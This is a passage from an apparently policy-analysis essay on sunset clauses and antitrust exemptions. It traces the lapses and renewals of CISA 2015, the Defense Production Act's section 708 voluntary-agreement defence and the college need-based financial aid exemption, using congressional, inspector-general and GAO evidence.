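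The November law extended the Act without amending it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised the law firm's clients to prepare for another lapse, which came eleven weeks later.

By early December 2026, the act was again within days of expiring. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested March 31. *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, described growing optimism in both parties about a funding deal, but lawmakers had not yet published its text. The main dispute was over how far to restrict President Trump's war on Iran, so the act's extension depended in part on those negotiations.

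### A renewal that reaches back

The February 2026 law replaced "September 30, 2025" with "September 30, 2026" in section 1510, according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026). It did not change the savings clause. The amended section covers one unbroken period starting in December 2015, so on a literal reading the act was in force during both lapses. The law firm Wiley Rein took that view in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, describing the renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date.

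A company that shared indicators in October 2025 can make a good argument that the exemption covers it. A plaintiff could reply that courts usually presume Congress does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless it says so clearly, and that here Congress only changed a date. During the autumn shutdown, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have expressly made the liability protections retroactive. A plaintiff could cite it as evidence that members knew how to write such a provision.

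Even a legally sound retroactive renewal helps only the companies that kept sharing information during the lapse, and it can't recover the warnings that others chose not to send. If Congress always renewed the act retroactively, lawyers might come to rely on that and advise their clients to keep sharing. In October 2025 they had no such precedent, because the act had never lapsed before.

### Why a popular law got short extensions

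The act had very broad support. The White House wanted to renew it for ten years, and Peters and Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed doing so without changes. In 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill by its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to renew the act through 2035 with some changes.

The main obstacle was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wanted any long renewal to include an amendment barring federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul said his proposal would stop the government from sending the FBI to threaten companies such as Twitter and Facebook. He objected in particular to the agency's work on online content during the Biden administration, including posts about COVID-19 and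 the 2020 election.

The agency's conduct has little to do with an act that lets companies warn each other about attacks. Peters accused Paul of confusing the agency with the act. Peters' shutdown bill and the House committee's bill would both rename the act, which would end the confusion over initials. Paul may have understood the difference and seen renewal as a bargaining chip. In 2025, he canceled a committee session at which Peters had expected members to consider renewal.

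Paul, a committee chairman, could stall a long renewal of this popular law only because it had an end date. He said he would support one if he got his amendment. Gerry had worried about the opposite problem, a minority keeping a bad law alive.

Rent extraction describes part of what happened, but Paul wanted other legislators to pass a different law and was not asking the protected companies for money or support. He could use the companies' protection as leverage over his colleagues.

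Supporters tried to bypass the committee by using the annual defense policy bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures because Congress has passed it every year for decades. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked the leaders of the armed services committees to include a ten-year renewal in the bill. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, led the effort, joined by groups representing banks, utilities, airlines and technology companies. They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

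The House version of the defense bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Paul had objected to earlier attempts to use the defense bill for a renewal. The defense bill itself passed the House in 2026 by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a contentious voter identification bill to the House version before sending it to the Senate.

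The stopgaps extended the act without settling any of this. They also made delay easier, because neither side had to give way once an eight-month or ten-week extension was available.

Paul's position will be weaker in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and he loses the chair. Peters is retiring, but the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, has co-sponsored his ten-year extension. Even then, a renewal would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

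### Whether Congress reviewed the antitrust exemption

Congress gave the act an end date to prompt debate over its liability protections and to keep it current with technology, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington. CNAS concluded that the deadline had produced uncertainty instead of reliable reform, and recommended making the core of the act permanent, or at least giving it a much longer term.

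The act required inspectors general to report to Congress every two years on how agencies shared information, including privacy procedures, classified material and barriers to sharing between agencies. They did not have to examine whether competitors had used the exemption to reduce competition, and the FTC had no duty to study the question.

Even a willing reviewer would have struggled to answer the question, because companies do not have to report what they send to each other. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) came out on September 26, 2025, four days before the act first expired, so Congress had almost no time to use the report.

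The approaching deadline led members of Congress to draft changes, mostly to the act's definitions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not expressly cover some equipment that attackers now target, such as the industrial control systems that run power plants. The act does not specifically address AI either. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update on distillation attacks. Several AI bills already borrow the act's definitions.

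These are sensible subjects for a review, but they concern what companies may share, and Paul's dispute with Peters was about speech. The antitrust exemption lapsed twice even though it was not at issue in the fight over renewal. Nobody argued that companies had used security calls to fix prices or that the exemption had raised prices for customers.

CNAS's verdict on the deadline is fair, with two qualifications. The act had only one full term, so the deadline has had only one real chance to produce reform. The House committee also unanimously approved a bill to update the law. That bill never reached the House floor, but permanent laws can also go years without repair, as Webb-Pomerene did.

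Daniel suggested renewing the present act for a medium term, which would keep its protections in force while Congress works on the AI changes. The stopgaps were supposed to do the same, but a ten-week extension is too short for a serious revision, and members then spend time on the next deadline that they might have spent on the revision. Daniel said the fight had already distracted people from other questions of cybersecurity policy.

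### Forecasts of a collapse

The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act's explicit permissions, exchanges of information and technical help between companies "may collapse", and the market for selling cybersecurity services to other companies may too. The warning was still in its May 2026 update, six months after the first lapse ended without such a collapse.

Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that information exchanges continued through the lapse, although companies had to reassess the risks. CNAS concluded that sharing had slowed but not collapsed.

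CNAS based its account of the slowdown on reports from two people. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a center where hospitals and other health organizations exchange threat information, reported that companies were less willing to share information with the federal government and that government agencies seemed to be sending less back. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said members were involving lawyers more often before sharing threat intelligence.

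Daniel saw less effect, telling Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But he thought the act's uncertain status might have discouraged organizations from starting to share information or from sharing more.

Daniel's account deserves some weight because he runs a group that depends on sharing and supports renewal, so he had little reason to play down the harm. But his members had already decided to exchange information and built the systems to do it, so they are the companies least likely to stop because of a six-week gap. He was also speaking a year after the first lapse, when the protections were back in force, and could have overlooked a short dip in sharing in October 2025.

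The pattern he described resembles the wind-power collapses, which hit new projects but not existing ones, though the reason is different. Existing participants in threat sharing had also lost their protection for new exchanges, but their contracts, equipment and colleagues who expected further warnings gave them reasons to continue. Newcomers had little to lose by waiting for Congress to act.

### What the government's counts can show

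The best published numbers are the inspector general's yearly figures for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal service that passes indicators between computers.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
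| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The figures end nine months before the first lapse, so they do not directly measure its effect. They do show that sharing could change substantially while the act was fully in force. Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The number of participants from outside the federal government, who benefit most from the legal protections, fell from 252 to 87.

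Legal protection was not enough to keep participants in the program. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach by the agency. The approaching deadline probably had little to do with the decline, since the largest drop came in 2021, more than four years before the act was due to expire.

The number of indicators is even harder to interpret. In 2022, one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, and the total fell by more than 90 percent. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without the platform, the year's total would have been under 2.3 million.

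If indicators had dropped by half in October 2025, either the lapse or a technical problem at one large participant might have been the cause. Counts of participating companies, and of new companies joining, would be better evidence. The 2024 figures also make Daniel's worry about newcomers more serious. A single newcomer supplied most of that year's indicators, so if the lapse led one similar platform to delay joining, the loss could be large even if every existing participant continued as before.

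The service covers only part of the sharing that the act protects. Companies also exchange warnings directly and through industry centers such as Health-ISAC, and those warnings may not appear in the federal totals. The inspector general's interviews don't make up for the missing data, because only 10 of the 135 participants that investigators approached replied, all of them private. These 10 found the service useful, but satisfied users are more likely to reply.

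The agency told the inspector general that it had no near-term plan to close the federal service even if the act expired. But its officials expected the volume of indicators to fall, and said they would weigh that against the service's running cost of about $1 million a month.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity in November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, the report relayed experts' concern that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools voluntarily. The experts wanted a long-term renewal. Their testimony helps explain why companies hesitate, but it does not measure what changed during the lapses.

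### The shutdown and the staff cuts

The first lapse covered the same six weeks as a government shutdown, when many federal employees were not working. The second also began when funding ran out. A drop in sharing during either period could have come from the missing legal protections, the missing staff, or both.

The direction of the information helps separate the effects of the lapse from those of the staff shortage. When the government sends companies fewer warnings, a shortage of staff is a more likely reason than the loss of the antitrust exemption, because the exemption protects competing companies, not federal agencies. Companies' reluctance to send information to the government fits the lapse better, because they had lost the act's protection from disclosure and lawsuits. Even that reluctance could have a simpler cause, since a company has less reason to report an attack if it doubts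 anyone is at work to read the report.

Staff and budget cuts continued after the shutdown ended. Daniel said the cybersecurity agency was sending out fewer alerts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains a public database of software flaws, now adds context to only some of those flaws. He blamed both changes on lower federal "staffing and dollars" for cybersecurity. Both changes affect what companies learn about threats, and a ten-year renewal of CISA 2015 would not reverse either one.

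Health-ISAC's two observations are therefore weak evidence about the antitrust exemption, because both concern exchanges with the government and the exemption mainly matters for exchanges between rivals. The Business Software Alliance's report that lawyers were becoming more involved is more relevant. It suggests that the lapse made sharing slower and more expensive, though a trade group seeking renewal had reason to emphasize the problem. Extra legal review could matter a great deal when a warning is useful for only a few hours.

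### How much antitrust risk the lapse created

The lapse removed a legal defense for sharing but did not make sharing illegal. *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, advised companies that they could keep sharing but should involve lawyers, record their reasons and revisit their agreements. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) listed several protections that companies had lost, including those for antitrust, liability and disclosure.

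Ordinary antitrust law poses relatively little risk to this sort of exchange. Competitors learn nothing about each other's prices, costs or future products from a malicious internet address, and blocking the address does not reduce anyone's output. A court would normally apply the rule of reason, and the benefits would be easy to explain.

Federal enforcers had said much the same before the act existed. In 2000, the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. In April 2014, the department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because threat information is usually technical and very different from information about prices or business plans.

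The legal background to that statement had become less settled by the time the act lapsed. The statement referred companies to the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. They did not withdraw the cybersecurity statement, and its reasoning about threat information does not depend on the guidelines, so it remained a good indication of how federal enforcers would view a routine exchange.

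The statement, like other agency guidance, could not prevent a private or state suit. Under CISA 2015, a company might have ended such a suit early by showing that the exchange met the act's conditions.

To win damages, though, a private plaintiff would have to show that the exchange harmed competition and injured the plaintiff's business or property. It is hard to think of a customer who would lose money because a bank blocked a criminal's computer. A software supplier is a more realistic plaintiff. If several banks told each other that its product was insecure and all stopped buying it in the same month, the supplier might claim that they had agreed on a boycott. But CISA 2015 does not protect boycotts, so even with the act in force, the banks would have to show that each decided on its own.

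The lapse therefore probably added little antitrust risk for routine warnings. Companies had better reason to worry about losing the protections against disclosure and non-antitrust lawsuits. That would help explain why the members of Daniel's group carried on much as before, and why the clearest complaint from Health-ISAC was about sharing with the government.

Congress learned less from the lapses than it could have because it let all the protections expire at once. If it had kept the disclosure and liability protections and let only the antitrust exemption expire, any change in sharing between rivals would have been better evidence of what the exemption was worth. Companies kept exchanging warnings, which shows that they could manage without the exemption for a few weeks when ordinary antitrust law already favored them. That offers little reassurance to rivals like Alder and Birch if they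 agree to delay their products.

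## The Defense Production Act: a temporary law with a permanent antitrust defence

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president steer American industry toward national defense. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 708 of the act gives competing companies an antitrust defence when they cooperate at the government's request. It is one of four sections outside the sunset clause, so the defence does not expire when the act does. However, each *voluntary agreement* that companies make under section 708 ends after five years unless federal officials renew it.

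### How the defence left the sunset clause

Congress passed the DPA in the first months of the Korean War. Its main surviving powers let the president move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue and pay companies to expand production of essential goods. Section 708 is for problems companies must solve together, such as a shortage no single supplier can fill.

For two decades the antitrust protection was due to expire with the rest of the act. A law of May 18, 1971 exempted it from expiry, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, which give no reason for the change. The DPA still had more than a year to run, so no deadline forced Congress to act. One plausible motive is that the act had looked unreliable the previous summer, when Congress extended it three times in under seven weeks, once for only about two weeks. A company that coordinated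 with its rivals at the government's request would want protection that did not depend on such votes.

Congress has changed section 708 since making it permanent. In December 1975, the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* amended the section and extended the rest of the act to 1977. The temporary powers had already expired on November 30, as Cannon (1975) noted in *Enrolled Bill S. 1537*, a White House memo to President Ford. That deadline gave Congress an occasion to revise the permanent defence, while companies that relied on it did not have to worry about losing it.

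### From a proposal to a protected agreement

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the government to start the process. The president can consult companies about an agreement only after finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The president can delegate this power only to Senate-confirmed officials. They must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and also need the attorney general's approval. The president can personally waive this ten-day consultation requirement after an event that damages critical infrastructure.

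The companies then work out the terms at meetings that the official or a delegate chairs, with representatives of the attorney general and the FTC's chairman present. The public gets at least seven days' notice. Outsiders can send written comments and can attend unless federal law lets agencies discuss the subject in private. A complete transcript goes to both antitrust agencies. Anyone who thinks the government is wrongly withholding the transcript can ask a federal court to order its release.

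Before an agreement can take effect, the official who will run it must certify in writing that it is necessary for national defense. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, who has no veto, must also find in writing that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and must publish that finding.

Once the agreement is running, a federal employee attends every meeting held to carry it out. The companies keep minutes and records, which the antitrust agencies can inspect. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, which makes it harder for a few large companies to use the agreement against smaller ones. The attorney general or the supervising official can change or end the agreement at any time. Companies then lose protection for what they do afterwards but keep it for what they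 did before, much as they would under a savings clause.

The defence covers civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law. A company that relies on it must prove that it followed the rules and the terms of the agreement, that its conduct fell within the agreement's scope, and that the government actively supervised it. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

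The agreement expires after five years unless the two officials repeat their certification and finding immediately beforehand, in which case they can extend it for another five years. There is no limit on the number of extensions. Each time, the attorney general has to find again that nothing less anticompetitive would achieve the same purpose, so it is not enough for the officials to say that the agreement has done no harm.

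This is close to the review that the Antitrust Modernization Commission wanted for every exemption, though it applies to each agreement rather than to the statute. The officials also have evidence of a kind that CISA 2015 did not produce. They have the transcripts and company records, and the attorney general and the FTC must study the agreements for harm to competition. The attorney general must report the results to Congress every year.

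A renewal under section 708 also needs two signatures instead of 60 votes in the Senate, so an unrelated dispute in Congress cannot delay it. But both signatories serve the president whose administration wants the agreement. An attorney general could sign a weak finding to please the White House, and the FTC could only advise against it.

### Nuclear fuel and pandemic supplies

Before uranium reaches a reactor, companies mine and mill the ore, convert it into a gas, enrich it and make it into fuel. An enrichment company has little reason to build a new plant if it doubts that anyone will convert enough uranium to supply it, and a conversion company may likewise doubt that enrichment companies will buy what it produces. They could resolve these doubts by telling each other what they plan to build. But competitors who discuss their future capacity could also agree to build less and keep prices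 high, so antitrust lawyers normally discourage such conversations.

The Energy Department formed a consortium of nuclear companies under section 708 to plan this expansion, and the Justice Department approved its agreement in 2025. In April 2026 the Justice Department approved an updated version and several *plans of action*, which set out how participants will carry out the agreement. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* (2026) describes the aim as ending reliance on foreign enriched uranium. The plans cover the whole supply chain, from mining to reprocessing used fuel.

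When the Justice Department published the April approval, the temporary parts of the DPA had about five months left. The consortium's agreement could run until at least 2030. Section 708 does not say whether an update restarts the five-year term. If the sunset clause had covered the defence, the companies would have been planning plants that take years to build while relying on a protection that Congress might let lapse that September.

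Five years is still short for a uranium plant, but the limit matters less because the companies need the defence mainly while they plan together. Once each has built its own plant, it can operate and compete for customers under ordinary antitrust law.

It is too early to tell whether the consortium will increase the fuel supply or restrain competition. In its announcement, the Justice Department applauds the companies for staying within antitrust law and promises to keep monitoring them with the FTC and the Energy Department, but it does not explain why a narrower agreement would have failed. A reviewer in 2030 would need better evidence, such as how much new capacity the companies built and whether fuel prices rose.

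In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 to make agreements with manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies so that they could coordinate information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Distributors that know where their competitors are sending masks can avoid oversupplying one city and leaving another with none, but they could also use that knowledge to divide up customers.

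The same five-year term may be too short for nuclear companies, which may still be planning when it ends, and too long for a pandemic agreement, because a shortage of masks can end years earlier. For such an agreement, the power to terminate early is therefore more important than the expiry date.

FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its DPA work during the pandemic. Section 708 requires a federal employee at every meeting that carries out an agreement, and the defence is unavailable without active supervision. A shortage of officials could therefore delay meetings or, at worst, leave companies without the protection they thought they had.

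### Lapses that left the defence in force

The rest of the DPA has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, in 1990–91 and in autumn 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gaps between the act's expiry dates and the dates of the laws that renewed it suggest several more lapses.

| Expiry date | Next renewal | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 20, 1990 | August 17, 1991 | Ten months |
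| September 30, 1991 | December 6, 1991 | Almost ten weeks |
| March 1, 1992 | October 28, 1992 | Eight months |
| September 30, 1995 | December 18, 1995 | Eleven weeks |
| September 30, 2003 | December 19, 2003 | Eleven weeks |
| September 30, 2025 | November 12, 2025 | Six weeks |

The powers may not have lapsed every time the dates show a gap, because a separate stopgap could have covered the one in 1995 or 2003. The lapses of 1991 and 1992 are more certain, because Congress backdated both renewals to the day the act had expired. Congress had also backdated an earlier renewal, in August 1991, after a lapse that spanned the whole Gulf War.

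The DPA and CISA 2015 expired together in autumn 2025. On November 12, President Trump signed a law that revived both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025). The annual defense policy bill then extended the DPA to September 30, 2026, so the DPA did not lapse a second time, as CISA 2015 did.

The Senate passed the next stopgap by 90 votes to 6 in August 2026, and the president signed it four weeks before the deadline, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) covers the DPA in one sentence, between a food aid program and fees for chemical regulation, which replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". In early December, the temporary parts of the act were again days from expiring.

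None of these lapses ended the antitrust defence, but a lapse can still cause trouble for companies that depend on it. Section 708 allows agreements that help provide for "the national defense". The DPA defines that term in a different section, which is not exempt from the sunset clause. The definition expressly includes energy production, which helps the nuclear consortium. If the definition lapsed, an opponent might argue that a new agreement about reactor fuel was not about national defense.

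The argument would be weaker against an agreement that officials had already approved, and Congress has often backdated its renewals. Still, drafters who want a permanent exemption inside a temporary law should also make permanent the definitions that the exemption relies on. A lapse also suspends the government's power to make new deals that help fund production, so companies could have a protected plan but no public money to carry it out.

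### What 53 renewals changed

The best evidence that the DPA's deadlines produced real revision is that in 1953 Congress renewed only three of the original act's seven titles and let the other four expire, as Neenan and Nicastro (2023) recount in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The expired titles had given the president powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labor disputes and restrict credit. These were the most intrusive parts of the law, and Congress could end them without assembling a majority for repeal.

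The sunset clause only partly explains why the four titles ended. The Korean War was almost over, so the government had much less need for wage controls, and Congress might have repealed the titles anyway. But the end date removed the risk of a veto, which had worried Elbridge Gerry.

Most later renewals involved less scrutiny. At least 20 of those listed in the act's amendment notes extended the expiry date by less than a year. A law enacted on October 4, 1990, extended the act only to October 5. Neenan and Nicastro counted 53 renewals by 2023. If their count was exact, the three extensions since then bring the total to 56.

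Levin (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that some renewals had changed little or nothing except the expiration date. He also found no sign that any president had used the act's subsidy powers from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Congress extended the act 21 times between 1970 and 1984. Lack of use evidently did not lead Congress to drop these powers, though a country may reasonably keep emergency powers it hopes not to need.

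For many years the DPA had a standing body to review it, which most temporary laws lack. The original act created a Joint Committee on Defense Production, drawn from the House and Senate banking committees, to examine the act's programs and advise on new legislation. Congress last funded the committee's staff in the 1970s. Even while the committee existed, Congress passed several extensions lasting only weeks, so having a reviewer did not guarantee a timely decision.

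Other renewals did amend the law. Congress has broadened the definition of national defense, made energy eligible for priority treatment, allowed businesses in some allied countries to receive assistance, set up a fund to pay for it, and changed the reporting rules many times. After 1953 the act's reach mostly grew. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-wider idea of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such subsidies. Still, Neenan and Nicastro agree that Congress has gradually expanded the definition.

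Recent spending supports Grabow's point. In October 2026, the administration used the DPA to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million into power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. Republican congressmen facing difficult elections joined officials for the announcements, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Congress's stopgap, passed a few weeks earlier, had extended the act without restricting how presidents could use it.

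The DPA's deadlines therefore produced one large reduction in the act's first three years, several substantive amendments that mostly enlarged it, and many extensions with little or no review. This record provides little evidence about whether deadlines would keep an antitrust exemption in check, because the exemption has not been at risk in the act's renewals for more than half a century.

### The pending rewrite of section 708

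The current deadline has at least led House members to draft a serious revision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the temporary powers to September 30, 2031. It would ordinarily require a declared emergency or disaster before the government could move its orders ahead of other customers'. The bill would also stop the government from using the DPA to acquire 15 percent or more of a company's shares.

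Section 708 would become section 308 and stay outside the sunset clause. Each agreement would still last five years, and the attorney general would still have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. The rules for meetings to carry out an approved agreement would also remain.

The bill would, however, remove many of the safeguards around the negotiations. Officials would still consult the attorney general and the FTC before approaching companies, but could do so the same day instead of ten days ahead. As introduced, the bill would also delete the requirements that the two antitrust agencies attend the negotiating meetings, that the public get notice and a chance to attend, and that a full transcript be kept. The supervising official could still impose these requirements by regulation, but would no longer have to.

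Cutting the transcript requirement for negotiations is risky. Once officials have approved an agreement, a company claiming the defence has to show that its conduct fell within the agreement's scope. Section 708 does not require that proof for negotiations, because there is no approved agreement yet, so a transcript is the best evidence of whether the companies were discussing a national shortage or their prices. Faster negotiations would help in a pandemic, but Congress could allow for that with an emergency exception, as it already does when an attack or disaster damages critical infrastructure.

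Other parts of the bill would make approved agreements more visible. Agencies would have to include their use of the section in annual reports, and a government website would describe voluntary agreements, including the companies involved, though officials could decide how much detail was appropriate. The bill would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would give future agreements like FEMA's a clearer legal basis.

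The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. In June its sponsor, Warren Davidson, also offered it as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

As in 1975, a deadline on the temporary powers has put the permanent defence on Congress's agenda. But members negotiating over subsidies and government shareholdings may pay little attention to the defence's safeguards, such as who keeps the transcript of a meeting. Revising an exemption can weaken its safeguards as easily as strengthen them.

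### The oil companies' expiring defence

Congress created a similar defence for oil companies in section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. The United States and other oil-importing countries had agreed to share supplies in an emergency. Sharing might require oil companies to reveal where their tankers were headed and agree to send some elsewhere.

The safeguards resemble those in section 708. Under the U.S. Code, meetings must ordinarily be open to congressional staff, consumers and the rest of the oil industry, and the antitrust agencies must receive the agenda in advance. But Congress gave the oil companies' defence an end date and repeatedly let the authority expire.

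Those gaps should have worried lawyers much more than the lapses of CISA 2015 did. Rivals who decide together which refinery gets a shipment are close to dividing up a market, which is ordinarily illegal per se. If losing an exemption ever makes companies stop cooperating, it should have done so during those gaps.

There is too little public evidence about the companies' participation during the gaps to know whether it did. Attendance lists from before, during and after each gap would help, but even a full set could be hard to interpret, because the work outside a crisis is mostly planning and exercises, which a company could miss for several months with little consequence. A gap during a serious oil shortage would provide better evidence, since companies would have urgent reasons to coordinate and no antitrust defence for doing so.

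## The college financial aid exemption: renewed for decades, then allowed to end

From 1992 to 2022, with two short gaps, an antitrust exemption let colleges agree on how to calculate what a student's family could afford. It covered only colleges that admitted students without considering their finances. Congress renewed it repeatedly, then let it expire on September 30, 2022, while colleges were still using it. Unlike the oil companies' exemption, it left a detailed public record, including a federal study and more than four years of litigation.

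### The case against the Ivy League and MIT

When a student applies for financial aid, a college estimates how much her family can pay (the *expected family contribution*) and offers aid toward the rest. If two colleges want the same student, each may offer more aid to win her. Aid is therefore one of the main ways expensive colleges compete on price.

From the 1950s, the eight Ivy League universities and MIT avoided competing for students through financial aid. They agreed to give aid only for financial need and made sure that a student admitted to several of them would get essentially the same offer from each. The Justice Department called this price fixing. The eight Ivy League universities accepted a consent decree in 1991 that in practice ended the arrangement, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Need-Based Educational Aid Antitrust Protection Act of 1997* (1997). MIT went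 to trial and lost, but the judge invited Congress to legislate.

In 1993 an appeals court sent MIT's case back to the trial court with instructions to give more weight to the social benefits MIT claimed. The Supreme Court had been less open to such arguments when the engineers' association defended its bidding ban on safety grounds. MIT and the government then settled, so the courts never decided whether those benefits were a sufficient defense.

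Congress had already passed a two-year exemption in 1992. Its replacement, section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994, largely followed the terms of MIT's settlement. Colleges could agree to award aid only for need, measure need by common principles, use a common application form, and exchange families' financial data through a third party. They could not agree on any particular student's award.

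The exemption applied only to colleges "at which all students admitted are admitted on a need-blind basis". The law defined need-blind as "without regard to the financial circumstances of the student involved or the student's family". *Application of the Anti-Trust Laws to Awarding of Need-Based Educational Aid*, from NAICU, the main lobby for private nonprofit colleges, reproduces the section.

### Four renewals

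| Became law | New expiry date | Term | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23, 1992 | September 30, 1994 | 2 years | First exemption |
| October 20, 1994 | September 30, 1997 | 3 years | Section 568 replaced it and allowed more kinds of agreement |
| September 17, 1997 | September 30, 2001 | 4 years | New wording on data exchange |
| November 20, 2001 | September 30, 2008 | 7 years | Ordered a federal study |
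| September 30, 2008 | September 30, 2015 | 7 years | Date only |
| August 6, 2015 | September 30, 2022 | 7 years | Removed data exchange |

House members tried to make the exemption permanent in 1997, 2001 and 2008. According to NAICU's *House Extends Anti-Trust Protection for Need-Blind Colleges*, the House passed a permanent version in 2001, and the Senate substituted a seven-year renewal and a study. The Senate substituted another seven-year renewal in 2008. The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2008* (2008), is still described in its own text as an act "to make permanent" the colleges' treatment, but it only changes "2008" to "2015". The president signed it on the day the exemption was due to expire.

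The 1997 renewal shows that Congress can extend an exemption at its deadline with little review. The House Judiciary Committee said it held no hearings because the bill only extended an existing law, and that it knew of no complaints. But the colleges had only recently adopted some general principles and had not formed the group that would run their collaboration, so there was little to complain about yet.

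The exemption lapsed for about three weeks in 1994 and about seven weeks in 2001. These gaps provide little evidence about whether a lapse stops cooperation, because the colleges did not start using a shared formula until 2002. The committee's 1997 bill would have guarded against such gaps by taking effect immediately before the old expiry date, no matter when the president signed it.

### The study Congress ordered

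By 2006, 28 selective private colleges belonged to the *568 Presidents' Group*, named after Section 568. The group had written a common formula called the *consensus approach*. In September 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Schools' Use of the Antitrust Exemption Has Not Significantly Affected College Affordability*, the study that Congress had ordered. It found that 25 of the 28 colleges used the formula, though only 13 used all of it. Several of the others said full adoption would cost too much.

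A shared formula can lower what colleges expect families to pay. The consensus approach capped how much of a home's value counted as money available for college. GAO calculated the effect on a Maryland family with an income of $120,000 and $350,000 in home equity. A college would expect the family to pay $42,449 with the cap and $58,243 without it.

To estimate the overall effect, GAO compared seven colleges that used the formula, including Cornell, Duke and Yale, with seven similar colleges that did not use the exemption, including Princeton and New York University. It applied difference-in-differences to data from 1995–96 and 2003–04, the same method Quandt and Jones used in their study of state sunset laws.

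| Yearly amount per student | Estimated effect of the formula | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid after grants | +$3,021 | −$2,026 to +$8,068 |
| All grants | −$749 | −$6,967 to +$5,470 |
| Grants based on need | +$6,125 | +$239 to +$12,011 |

GAO concluded that the formula had no significant effect on what students paid. Need-based grants rose, but other grants, such as academic scholarships, probably fell by a similar amount. Low-income students received more aid in total, but the increase was probably in loans or campus jobs, and they were no more likely to enroll.

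Over five school years, the published price of tuition, room and board rose 13 percent after inflation at the colleges using the exemption, compared with 9 percent at the seven comparison colleges and 7 percent at all other private nonprofit four-year colleges. That difference alone does not show that the exemption raised prices, and most of those years came before many of the colleges had adopted the formula.

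The colleges had hoped that students with several offers would see more similar estimates of what their families should pay, and could then choose on grounds other than cost. GAO found no such effect. The estimates for a typical student varied by about $6,000 both among the colleges using the exemption and among the others.

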